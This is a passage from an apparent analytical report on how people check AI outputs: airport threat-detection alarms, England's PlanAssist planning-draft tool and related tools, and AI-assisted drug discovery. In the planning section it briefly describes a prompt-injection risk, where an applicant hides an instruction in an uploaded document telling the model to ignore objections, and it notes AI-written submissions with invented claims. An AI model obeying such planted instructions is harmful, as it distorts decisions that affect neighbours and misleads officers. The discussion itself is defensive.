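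The 2025 experiment also showed that a wrong mark can cause officers to miss knives as well as waste time on a search. The aid was meant to find only explosives, but officers' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher when it sometimes marked a harmless spot in an image with a gun or knife elsewhere. Officers may stop searching an image once they have dealt with a mark.

All of these experiments come from overlapping teams in Switzerland. The sessions in 2022 and 2025 lasted 60 to 90 minutes, prohibited items appeared in 12.5% or 24% of the images, and experts had placed the alarms by hand. Officers may well miss more at the end of a week of real shifts, where threats are far rarer.

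### Test images in real bags

An airport can't measure its officers' hit rates from real threats. In the example of a million bags, an officer who views 1,000 images a shift sees one threat in ten shifts, and probably nobody will know if the officer misses it. Many countries therefore require *threat image projection*, in which the scanner inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who reports the item learns at once that it was a test.

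The tests raise the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. At 2%, an officer who views 1,000 images a shift gets 20 tests per shift, or 400 in a month of 20 shifts. If the officer's true hit rate is 90%, 400 tests estimate it to within about 3 percentage points, compared with about 13 for a single day's 20 tests. Monthly scores can therefore show which officers need training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers who fall below a set standard must take training.

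Becker and colleagues also asked whether such tests help people find the real targets. In their main experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Half of the students saw these in a single block. The others saw them scattered through the work, always containing a T, much like projected threats. Both versions improved the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took slightly longer to answer that no target was there, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

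Follow-up experiments suggest that the benefit is narrow. When students had to look for either a T or an O, the tests helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that students turned their attention more quickly to items resembling the test targets, but did not inspect more items. The feedback seemed to matter less than the impression that targets were common. Students searching for letters are doing a very different task from officers screening baggage, so these results may not apply at airports. If they do, testing officers mostly with guns will make them better at finding guns, and airports will have to keep their test images similar to the threats officers most need to find.

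Test images also change how often officers see the software's alarms prove correct. Suppose that 1% of images contain a simulated explosive and the software marks these as reliably as real ones. In 100,000 images, it would raise about 900 true alarms on tests and 4,950 false alarms, so around one alarm in six or seven would be correct. That should weaken the cry-wolf effect. But alarms on real bags are no more trustworthy than before, and almost every threat the officer finds will be a test.

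Hospitals can instead have two people read every scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double reading. Having two officers read every X-ray image would double the labour, which few airports would accept.

### Every image, or only the alarms

Airports can have an officer look at every image, with the software's marks on it, or let the software clear all images without an alarm and show the officer only the rest. The second arrangement, which suppliers call *image on alarm only*, is a form of deferral. In the example, it cuts the officers' work from 1,000,000 images to 50,085, but nobody sees the other 949,915 images, which include 10 threats.

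At the rates in the experiments, officers viewing those images would find only some of the ten threats, about two if they were hard to recognise and six or more if they were easy. At five seconds an image, viewing them all would take about 1,300 hours, or between 220 and 660 hours for each threat found. At an assumed $50 an hour, the higher figure comes to $33,000, which is little to pay for stopping a bomb.

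The conclusion reverses if bombs are much rarer than the example assumes, as they surely are. If one bag in 100 million held a bomb, the same calculation would put the cost at $330 million per bomb found, and the money might save more lives elsewhere in security. If the threats are mostly knives, there are many more to find, but each does less harm on average. An airport must therefore specify which threats it is looking for, and how many it expects, before it can decide on alarm-only viewing.

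Fatigue may favour the alarm-only arrangement. Officers would have about a twentieth of the images to view, so they could take more time over each, and a threat would be present in one image in 557 instead of one in 10,000. Suppose officers who view everything act on a share a of the 90 true alarms and find a share c of the 10 unmarked threats. Officers who view only alarms act on a share b of the 90. The alarm-only arrangement finds more threats if

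90b > 90a + 10c, or b − a > c/9.

To make up for the images they no longer see, officers would need to act on only 4.4 percentage points more of the true alarms if c is 40%, or 6.7 points more if c is 60%. Officers in the 2022 experiment dismissed around half of the true alarms, so they could improve by that much, but none of these experiments tested whether officers act on more true alarms when they see fewer images. An airport that already searches every flagged bag has nothing to gain in this way, because its officers can't dismiss true alarms.

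The number of missed threats could also rise above ten. A 90% hit rate is an average over the items in a test, and an attacker who learned what the software misses would choose one of those items. If officers viewed a random share of the unmarked images, he would still risk discovery, but the airport would learn little about what the software misses. A 1% sample of the unmarked images in the example is about 9,500 images and would contain, on average, only 0.1 threats, so the airport would need to plant test items to measure the misses.

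CASRA recommended in 2021 that officers continue to view every image, however alarms are handled. The software of the time did not check for guns and knives, and it missed some bombs that people could see. Having officers view only the images that trigger alarms makes sense only if prohibited-item detection software now finds weapons reliably and people now find few explosives that the software misses. Both conditions can be checked by measuring hit rates.

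### Frankfurt, Nashville and Maastricht

At Frankfurt Airport, software marks prohibited items on CT scans and security staff decide what to do about them, Passenger Terminal Today reports. The airport's operator, Fraport, announced in January 2026 that the software was in use in all terminals, on more than 50 CT scanners made by Smiths Detection. The German interior ministry and the federal police set the certification requirements, and Fraport says it tested the software extensively before the rollout. The report gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the software helps or how often staff overrule it.

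The TSA and a laboratory of the US Department of Homeland Security tested alarm-only viewing in a field assessment in Nashville, using software from the company SeeTrue, according to a press release from SeeTrue (2026) dated 16 June. The laboratory had chosen the product for evaluation in May 2023, and an earlier demonstration took place at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas. SeeTrue calls the laboratory tests successful and says the aim is to improve efficiency and security, but it publishes no results from the laboratory or either airport. The trial shows that US authorities take the idea seriously enough to test it on real passengers' bags, but it doesn't show that the idea works.

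Smiths Detection's scanner at Maastricht Aachen Airport went into use on 1 July 2026. It screens hold baggage, so it is not directly relevant to the cabin checkpoint. Passenger Terminal Today describes it as the first operational AI-driven system of its kind. The companies say that it detects threats more accurately and raises fewer false alarms, but again give no figures. It can process more than 1,800 bags an hour, or one every two seconds, too fast for a single officer to inspect every image properly. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the officer would still have to check about 90 false alarms an hour.

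Authorities test many of these machines but withhold key performance figures. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) lists explosives detectors for cabin baggage that have been through its common evaluation programme. The list gives the equipment, the standard it met and the date, but no detection rates. An older National Academies report sets out the US certification rules for explosives detectors, but prints the minimum detection rate as "X" and the maximum false alarm rate as "Y". There is a good reason for secrecy, since an attacker could use the figures, but it leaves the public to rely on vendors' general claims and on experiments with simulated detectors.

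ECAC's list shows how specific a test result is. It has two entries for the same scanner, Analogic's ConneCT, with different versions of the detection algorithm (9.04 and 9.07), because each approval covers a particular combination of hardware and software. The Maastricht system is appealing partly because its makers can keep training an additional detection layer to recognise new materials and methods. Each round of training can change the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and officers who have learned when to trust the old version will not know whether these rates have changed until someone tests the new one.

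## Checking drafted planning decisions

In May 2026, three English councils began testing software that drafts planning decisions. A planning officer who receives a draft has more to check than an airport officer, who can check an alarm by opening the bag. The draft contains many separate claims about the site, the rules and the neighbours' views, and it may also leave something out.

### How a council decides on a home extension

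Homeowners in England who want to build an extension or convert a loft often have to apply to the local council for planning permission. These householder applications make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications made each year, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*.

The council first checks that the form and drawings are complete, then invites comments from neighbours. A planning officer looks up the restrictions on the site, such as a tree preservation order, which protects particular trees, or a conservation area, where new building must respect the area's historic character. The officer compares the proposal with national and local policies, considers any objections and writes a report recommending approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Officers decide many cases on the council's behalf, and a committee of councillors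 decides others. A national scheme that took effect on 31 October 2026 sets out which cases officers must decide.

This work involves both checking facts and making judgements. Urbanist Architecture explains in *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) that a dataset can show that a house is in a conservation area, but someone has to judge whether an extension would preserve or enhance the area's character.

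Councils have eight weeks to decide a householder application unless the applicant agrees in writing to wait longer. O'Malley explains in *Here's how the government is using AI* that decisions can run late because councils have a fixed number of officers to handle them.

### What PlanAssist drafts

The government's new tool, PlanAssist, prepares the officer's report. The housing ministry, MHCLG, first called it Augmented Planning Decisions. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2 million contract, and it runs on Google's language model Gemini. The table's left-hand columns follow OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*. The right-hand column lists what an officer would need to do to check each output.

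| Step | What the software produces | How an officer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A check that the applicant has supplied every document and drawing | Open the files |
| Constraints | The protections that affect the site, such as tree orders | Search the council's maps and records |
| Policies | A comparison with local and national planning rules | Read the rules and measure the drawings |
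| Objections | The concerns that neighbours have raised | Read the letters |
| Report | A draft with citations, which the officer can edit | Weigh the case and look for anything missing |

Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* adds that the tool recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. Officers can click on each part of the analysis to see the information behind it, and can amend or overrule the recommendation.

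The tool therefore does some evaluation as well as computing. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that the officer will still balance competing considerations. But the ministry's contract award notice, which Dezeen quotes, lists "evaluating planning balance, and decision reasoning" among the processes to automate. Planning balance means weighing a proposal's benefits against its harms. A draft that recommends refusal already reflects one such weighing, so the two statements are compatible only if the officer actually weighs the case again.

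### The results from three councils

The first councils to test the tool were Barnet and Camden in London and Dorset in the south-west. MHCLG chose them because their planning conditions and computer systems differ. In June the ministry expected to add nine or ten more councils if the tests went well. In October 2026 it announced 12, including Bristol, Newcastle, Nottingham and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month phase that uses live applications. The government wants to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027, but councils won't have to use it.

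*Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account, reports that the tool reduced assessment times by up to 58%. According to OKdiario, the company also says officers approved more than 70% of the drafted reports without changes.

Both figures come from the project's promoters. According to OKdiario, they have not published how many applications they analysed, how they measured the time saved or how many mistakes the software made, and no independent evaluation has appeared. The long-run share of reports approved unchanged is much less certain if the sample was small. If officers approved 15 of 21 reports unchanged, that share could plausibly lie anywhere between 50% and 86%, whereas if they approved 1,500 of 2,100, it would lie between about 69% and 73%. Some outside scrutiny has begun, as a committee of the London Assembly, the body that holds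 the city's mayor to account, is investigating AI in planning (London Assembly, *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*, 2026).

The size of the time saving is also unclear. OKdiario notes that Google DeepMind's post describes 58% as a maximum in one paragraph and as an average in another. If three councils saved 58%, 40% and 22%, for example, the maximum would be 58% but the average would be 40%.

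The 58% figure refers to the hours an officer works on the assessment, while a homeowner cares about the weeks until a decision. Suppose an officer spends ten hours on an application, six of them on tasks that the software shortens by 58%. The total falls to about six and a half hours, so the officer can handle about 50% more applications. That would help a council with a long backlog, but it would do little for an application that spends most of its eight weeks waiting for revised drawings. Whether the government can meet its aim of cutting the average from eight weeks to four therefore depends on what is delaying applications, as Urbanist Architecture argues.

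### Why approval is not accuracy

An officer may approve a draft unchanged because it is correct or because they missed a mistake. An officer may also edit a sound draft, perhaps to improve the wording. The table shows two invented trials with the same approval rate.

| Of 100 reports | Better drafts, weak checking | Worse drafts, perfect checking |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 10 | 23 |
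| Errors that officers catch | 3 | 23 |
| Sound drafts that officers edit anyway | 20 | 0 |
| Reports approved unchanged | 77 | 77 |
| Errors that get through | 7 | 0 |

Here, the software that makes more than twice as many errors leads to better decisions because the officers using it catch all its errors. Someone who saw only the 77% figure could not tell these trials apart.

Let e be the share of drafts with an error, c the share of those errors that officers catch, and s the share of sound drafts that they edit. Then

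share approved unchanged = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e(1 − c),

and the share of all reports in which an error gets through is e(1 − c). PlanAssist's promoters have published an approximate value for the left-hand side of the equation and none of the three quantities on the right. The approval rate can also rise for a bad reason. If the officers in the weak-checking trial stopped reading the drafts altogether, they would approve all 100 unchanged, and ten errors would get through instead of seven.

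Agreement on the final recommendation would not show that the software works well either. Google DeepMind describes householder applications as usually simple to approve, so software that always recommended approval would usually be right, as would a security scanner that never raised an alarm. A useful evaluation would report results separately for applications that the council should refuse.

### Finding the errors that officers approve

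Councils could plant errors in drafts to measure how well officers check them. For example, before an officer sees a draft, someone removes a tree preservation order from it or inserts a measurement from an old drawing. The council records whether the officer notices the error, then corrects the draft before issuing a decision. Airports similarly test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

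If officers find 15 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%. If they also correct three genuine errors per 100 reports, the best estimate is that the drafts contained 3 / 0.3 = 10 genuine errors and seven got through. If they instead find all 50 planted errors and correct 23 genuine ones per 100 reports, the estimate is that the drafts contained 23 and none got through. The method therefore distinguishes the two trials in the table, provided the council records which edits corrected an error and which only changed the wording.

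Catching 15 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate between about 19% and 44%, so three corrections could imply anywhere from seven to 16 errors in total. The estimated catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the software's real ones.

A blind second assessment tests the finished report instead. Another officer works through the same application from the original documents, without seeing the draft or the first officer's conclusion. In a random sample of 100 reports approved unchanged from each trial, a perfect second assessment would find errors in about nine from the weak-checking trial and in none from the other.

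Second assessors make mistakes too, and they may reasonably disagree about whether an extension is too large. The council therefore needs to know how often two officers disagree when neither uses the software. If unaided pairs reach different recommendations in 8% of cases, and the rate rises to 13% when one of them had a draft, the extra five percentage points need explaining. Disputes about facts, such as whether a tree order exists, are easier to settle because the council can look them up. Repeating one assessment in 20 would take about 5% of the original assessment time, which would reduce a 58% time saving to 53%.

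Appeals provide an outside judgement at no extra cost to the trial. An applicant can ask the Planning Inspectorate, a national body, to reconsider a refusal. It would be a warning sign if inspectors overturned refusals that began as PlanAssist drafts more often than comparable refusals written without it. But neighbours in England have no equivalent right to appeal against an approval and can challenge it only in court, on legal grounds. A draft that overlooked the loss of light to a neighbour's kitchen could therefore lead to a bad approval that never appears in the appeal figures.

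The 12-month phase is a good opportunity for a fair comparison. Councils could randomly assign each suitable application to an officer with or without PlanAssist, then compare total time, errors and appeals. None of the published plans mentions such a comparison.

### Errors that leave no trace in the draft

Citations help an officer check what a report contains, because the officer can click through to a quoted policy and compare the words. Urbanist Architecture warns that omissions are harder to catch, because a report that never mentions a constraint can still look complete. It advises officers to compare the draft with source records, current drawings and the known constraints on the site.

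A summary may omit a valid objection because the neighbour expressed it badly, or leave out the only photograph that shows how close a window is. An assessment may also rely on an outdated drawing. If the applicant has since removed an upstairs window from the design, the assessment's conclusion about overlooking will not apply to the current proposal.

An applicant could also deliberately cause an omission by uploading a document with a hidden instruction telling the model to ignore objections. In Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*, a Google Cloud executive says its protected environment allows the government to reduce this risk, but the article gives no test results. If the software misreads a policy, officers may have to find and revisit every council assessment that relied on that reading.

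### Old maps and new comments

Checking is much simpler when an officer can compare the output directly with an original. Extract, a government tool available to every English council since June 2026, turns old planning documents into digital data. It handles conservation areas, tree preservation orders and Article 4 directions, which remove the right to make certain changes without applying for permission. According to Computer Weekly, language models, including Gemini, first read details such as dates and locations from the text, and image-analysis software then traces the boundaries on the map.

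Officers review everything Extract produces before they export it. If the software has drawn a boundary along the wrong side of a road, they can see the mistake by checking the scanned map. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that about two thirds of cases needed only minor edits, which implies that about a third needed more work. This is better evidence than PlanAssist's approval rate because officers could compare Extract's output with the correct answer.

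An official in Stoke-on-Trent said the data his council extracted were 100% accurate, but acknowledged that the sample was small. If a council checked 20 records and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Extract with the ministry, has published a full evaluation report. Outsiders therefore have more to examine than they do for PlanAssist, although the evaluators helped to build the tool.

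For some types of document, Extract does in two minutes what can take an officer up to two hours, a saving of about 98%. Yet the government expects it to save the average council about 255 of more than 500 hours, or roughly half. The government does not explain the gap, though review and correction may account for part of it.

An error missed in this review becomes harder to find later. Suppose Extract wrongly records a protected tree as being in the garden next door, and the council's planning software relies on that record. A neighbour who applies for an extension will probably object that there is no such tree, but the tree's actual owner has no reason to complain if the draft decision on their own extension fails to mention it.

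Summaries of public comments are harder to check than maps. A council consulting residents on its local plan, the document that sets its planning policies, may receive thousands of responses, which take weeks to read and summarise, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed a tool, PlanAI, to help. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in the first trial, and that efficiency gains were around 90% in an extended pilot with five other planning authorities. These figures exclude the time spent removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the software, which took some authorities two to three weeks.

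Officers found some mistakes in the output. In Greenwich, the software attached some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. Some reports elsewhere in the pilot did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from those that few had. An officer who knows the plan can notice such mistakes by reading the output, but may not notice a missing objection, because nothing in the summary points to it. To be certain that the summary omitted nothing, an officer in Greenwich would have to read all 3,000 comments from the 600 respondents, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

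A quicker check is for an officer to pick 100 comments at random and look for the substance of each one in the summary. If the software has left out 5% of the comments, the sample will contain about five of those, and the chance that it contains none is under 1%.

Sampling works well for finding routine losses but poorly for finding a single decisive point. If only one of 3,000 comments mentions that a proposed housing site floods, a sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of including it. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, observes that one good argument can affect a planning outcome, while 100 poor ones are unlikely to carry much weight. Officers could reduce the risk by reading some responses in full, starting with those from flood authorities and other specialist bodies, but they cannot know in advance which resident has noticed something important.

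Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of having software summarise their comments. About 5% did so in its latest consultation, and officers analysed their responses by hand. Those responses can't be used to test the software, because people who opt out may write different comments from those who don't. A random 5% analysed by both methods would be a better test.

### The Planning Inspectorate's rules

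The Planning Inspectorate updated its guidance on AI on 23 September 2026. The guidance covers material that people submit to the Inspectorate, so it applies when a council defends a refusal on appeal but does not govern the council's everyday use of PlanAssist.

Anyone who uses AI to prepare such material should include a short statement. According to Haycock, the statement must say what the AI was used for and how, and identify the relevant paragraphs, sections or images. It must also describe the checks made and confirm that the party takes responsibility for accuracy. If a document draws on several experts, each one who used AI should make a separate declaration. Councils and applicants who use AI to summarise consultation responses must still supply the original documents.

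The requirement to supply originals is probably the most useful for finding errors, because an objector can see whether the summary left out their point. The statement about checks is less informative, because a council can truthfully write that an officer reviewed a draft without revealing how long the review took or how many mistakes the officer found.

In 2024 the guidance required parties to name the AI tools they used and label AI-generated content within the document. In February 2026 the Inspectorate replaced the labels with a statement and added a "golden rule" that makes each party responsible for the accuracy of its AI-generated material. The September version no longer requires the tool's name. This shortens the statement, but if one version of a tool turns out to misread a policy, inspectors cannot find the affected cases from the statements alone.

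The guidance isn't legally binding, though improper use of AI may count as unreasonable behaviour and leave a party liable for costs. In examinations of nationally significant infrastructure projects, examiners can reject a submission that fails to disclose how AI was used. Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70* favours stronger wording about costs for people who submit objections that an AI has invented. Haycock reports a growing number of very long AI-written submissions that contain factual errors and don't declare the use of AI. He also sees officials using AI more to summarise these submissions, so an officer may now read an AI summary that repeats a false claim from an AI-written submission.

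### Letting software check the officers

Garry Miley, an architect who teaches at South East Technical University in Ireland, argues in an essay for The Journal that some systems would benefit from having computers in the loop to watch the people. He thinks those concerned with keeping a human in the loop tend to overlook how unreliable humans are. Irish planning gives officials wide discretion, which he believes makes their decisions inconsistent and reduces public confidence in the system.

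He would have software check whether applications are complete and comply with policy, and whether drawings meet building regulations. People would decide questions of taste. His example is a disputed proposal to redevelop a shopping centre on St Stephen's Green in Dublin. Instead of requiring that building heights "respond to their surroundings", the city's plan could limit buildings there to seven storeys, and software could enforce the limit. Any appeal could then focus on the design of the new entrance, which even the scheme's supporters dislike.

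Miley gives no figures on how inconsistent planners are, but his premise is plausible because experts in other fields often disagree with each other and with themselves. His proposed software would also be better than PlanAssist at preventing omissions because it would compare every application with the same list of rules, though it would repeat any mistake in that list.

The best objection concerns Miley's own condition that precise rules replace vague policy language, which he acknowledges would be the hard part. Once Dublin has chosen a seven-storey limit, applying it is easy and may not require AI. Choosing seven rather than six or eight is the difficult judgement, and residents may dispute that choice as Boston's parents disputed the new school hours. A precise rule also treats different sites alike, but Urbanist Architecture notes that an extension may be acceptable on one plot and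 unacceptable next door because of which way the house faces or where a neighbour's windows are.

If the city keeps the vague wording, the software will apply one interpretation of it consistently, but somebody still has to show that the interpretation is good. Miley suggests training the model on past decisions, but he considers those decisions inconsistent, so the model could learn the planners' biases along with their good judgement.

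Software could still check planners' decisions without making them. An officer would record a recommendation first, and the software would then flag any constraint the officer had missed and any similar case that had ended differently. The officer could change the recommendation or explain why this case was different. The council would get an independent comparison for each application but lose most of the time PlanAssist saves, because the officer would have to complete the assessment before seeing the software's work. A council could reduce the lost time by handling a random one in 20 applications this way and using drafts for the rest.

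## Evaluating drug candidates and trial evidence

Drug developers can give a proposed drug to some patients and a placebo to others, then compare how the two groups do, whereas no experiment can show whether a council should have refused a loft conversion. The trial's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the software's reasoning was or how firmly the project leader believed it.

### From the laboratory to the regulator

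A candidate drug has to pass a series of tests, which generally become slower and more expensive. The table follows rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein, TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the steps up to phase 1.

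| Step | What it tests | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assay | Whether the molecule acts on its target | Blocks TNIK |
| Animal study | Effects and harms in a living body | Less scarring in several organs |
| Phase 1 | Safety, and how the body absorbs and clears the drug | 78 healthy volunteers |
| Phase 2 | Safety in patients, the dose and first signs of benefit | 71 patients for 12 weeks |
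| Phase 3 | Whether a larger group of patients benefits | 320 patients planned, for 52 weeks |
| Regulator | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use | Still to come |

Large trials usually have three features that limit the influence of opinion. Patients are assigned to the drug or the placebo at random, so doctors can't steer the healthier ones towards the drug. The trial is double-blind, meaning neither the patients nor the staff know who is taking the placebo. And the researchers name their main measure, the *primary endpoint*, in advance, so they can't later pick whichever measure happened to look best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure, it has a 64% chance of looking effective on at least one of 20 independent measures.

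People still choose the dose, the comparison and the endpoint, and after each step they decide whether the results justify the cost of the next. A trial can measure how much a drug slows scarring, but people have to judge how much risk of liver damage a patient should accept in return.

### Baricitinib, a search whose answer held up

In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London company, began looking for an approved drug that might treat COVID-19. They used a *knowledge graph*, a network that links drugs, genes, proteins and diseases by relations such as "this drug blocks this protein". According to *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*, the graph combined dozens of databases with machine-read research papers, and algorithms estimated how reliable the links were and filled in missing ones.

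Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) give the company's own account in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*. They describe a repeated exchange between scientists and the software. Machine learning extracted new relations from recent papers, and scientists queried the graph, looked at the results and refined their queries.

They settled on baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis pill already known to block JAK1 and JAK2, enzymes that relay inflammatory signals. It might therefore calm the immune overreaction in severe cases. The graph also suggested that it would block AAK1 and GAK, two enzymes that help viruses enter cells. Laboratory experiments confirmed that baricitinib acts on both, according to *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*. The review says that the AI sped up the hypothesis, but that later tests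 had to determine whether it was correct.

Baricitinib was already approved, so doctors knew a good deal about its safety and could move quickly to large trials in patients. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults* summarises the main trials.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | Baricitinib and the antiviral remdesivir, against remdesivir alone | Faster recovery, the primary endpoint |
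| COV-BARRIER | Baricitinib against placebo, added to standard care | No clear effect on the primary endpoint, but fewer deaths by day 28 |
| ACTT-4 | Baricitinib against the steroid dexamethasone, both with remdesivir | No difference in survival without a ventilator, but more adverse events on dexamethasone |

The COV-BARRIER trial was hard to interpret. Baricitinib did not clearly reduce the primary endpoint, which combined death with needing a ventilator or high-flow oxygen, although fewer patients who received the drug died. Researchers usually treat a good result on another measure as a lead to confirm, because a trial with many measures can produce one by chance. But death matters more to patients than needing oxygen equipment, and recording it requires no judgment.

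Pooled results from the trials supported the finding on deaths. *The Efficacy and Safety of Janus Kinase Inhibitors for Patients With COVID-19* combined three randomised trials with 2,659 patients and found a risk ratio of 0.64 for death by day 28 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Manoharan and Lee (2022), in *Baricitinib for the Management of SARS-CoV-2-Infected Patients*, combined four trials and found a ratio of 0.74 (0.58 to 0.94). In a group where 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, a ratio of 0.74 means about 74 deaths, with an interval of 58 to 94. Results also varied across the four trials more than chance would readily explain, so the benefit probably depends on the patients and their other treatment.

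The benefit for the sickest patients is less clear. *HIV and COVID-19 Co-Infection* reports that in a part of COV-BARRIER with critically ill patients, 39% died on baricitinib and 58% on placebo. The analysis of three trials found a ratio of 0.77 for patients on ventilators or heart-lung support, but the interval ran from 0.51 to 1.15, so the result is also consistent with no benefit.

These trials tested whether the drug helps, not whether the graph's full explanation was right. All of the benefit could come from reducing inflammation, which specialists already knew baricitinib did, and none from keeping the virus out of cells. The similar survival on dexamethasone, a steroid that also reduces inflammation, fits that possibility. One success also doesn't establish a hit rate for this kind of search. Calculating one would require counting the other drugs that similar software proposed and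 how many of them worked.

### Rentosertib, a designed drug with early results

Rentosertib is a harder test of AI than baricitinib was, because both the target and the molecule were new. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) credits one program, PandaOmics, with prioritising the target, TNIK, and another, Chemistry42, with generating and refining the molecule. People chose the disease, ran the laboratory and animal studies, and decided to go on to trials. It took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate.

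Insilico Medicine says its projects typically take 12 to 18 months to nominate a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years in traditional drug discovery, and require making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules. It also reports that every candidate advanced to the studies that prepare for human trials. That success rate is weak evidence of the molecules' quality, because a company has a lot of control over which candidates it nominates and continues to fund.

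The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is stronger evidence. It randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. It met its primary endpoint, safety, with similar rates of adverse events in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare adverse events.

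The trial drew attention for a secondary result. Forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The 95% intervals, reported in the health-care journal AJMC, run from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo.

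The interval for the drug excludes zero, but it shows only that those patients improved. To judge the drug, one has to look at the gap between the groups:

98.4 − (−20.3) = 118.7 ml.

The uncertainty in the gap includes the uncertainty in both averages. Half the width of an interval is 87.5 ml for the drug and about 95.9 ml for the placebo. For independent groups these combine as

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml,

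so the approximate interval for the gap runs from −11 to 249 ml. A large benefit is quite possible, and so is none. Looking at the best of three doses also tends to flatter the drug, although the improvement did rise with the dose.

Each group had only about 18 patients, so an error of 600 ml in one patient's lung capacity would shift the group's average by about 33 ml. In two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, lung capacity differed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment, and Insilico also published an analysis without them. The quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", and the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

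*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* already lists rentosertib as a success for AI-assisted target selection and drug design. It is a success in that people can take the molecule and it is worth testing further, but it is still not known whether blocking TNIK treats the disease.

The phase 3 trial should provide much better evidence. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China, with the yearly decline in lung capacity as its primary endpoint. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if everything goes well. Software can shorten the search for a molecule, but not the 52 weeks each patient must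 spend in the trial.

### Zasocitinib and a familiar target

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has much stronger clinical results. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme in the same family as the ones baricitinib blocks. In laboratory tests, it was more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for related enzymes. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger, whose software combines physical simulation of molecules with machine learning. The Japanese drug company Takeda agreed to buy it in 2022 for $4 billion upfront, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*.

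Two phase 3 trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients. The table shows one of the trials' two primary endpoints, the share of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The figures come from Takeda.

| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast, an existing pill | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| Second trial | 69% | 30% | 13% |

The gap of nearly 60 percentage points over placebo appeared in both trials, and chance is very unlikely to explain either result. Takeda then tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that also blocks TYK2. After 16 weeks, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted Takeda's application and should decide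 in the first quarter of 2027.

Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis, so these trials tested the design of a molecule, not the choice of a target. The comparison with Sotyktu is more informative about design because the two drugs share a target. But it involves only one pair of drugs, and BioSpace's phrase "designed with AI" loosely describes a project in which chemists also relied on physics. The trials can't show how much of the advantage came from machine learning.

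### REC-994, a promising signal that disappeared

The American company Recursion also had a long-running search for a drug to treat cerebral cavernous malformations. These are clusters of enlarged, leaky blood vessels in the brain or spinal cord that can cause seizures and strokes, and no drug treats them. Chris Gibson, later Recursion's chief executive, began the search as a graduate student at the University of Utah. Gibson, Zhu and colleagues described it in *Strategy for Identifying Repurposed Drugs for the Treatment of Cerebral Cavernous Malformation* (2014).

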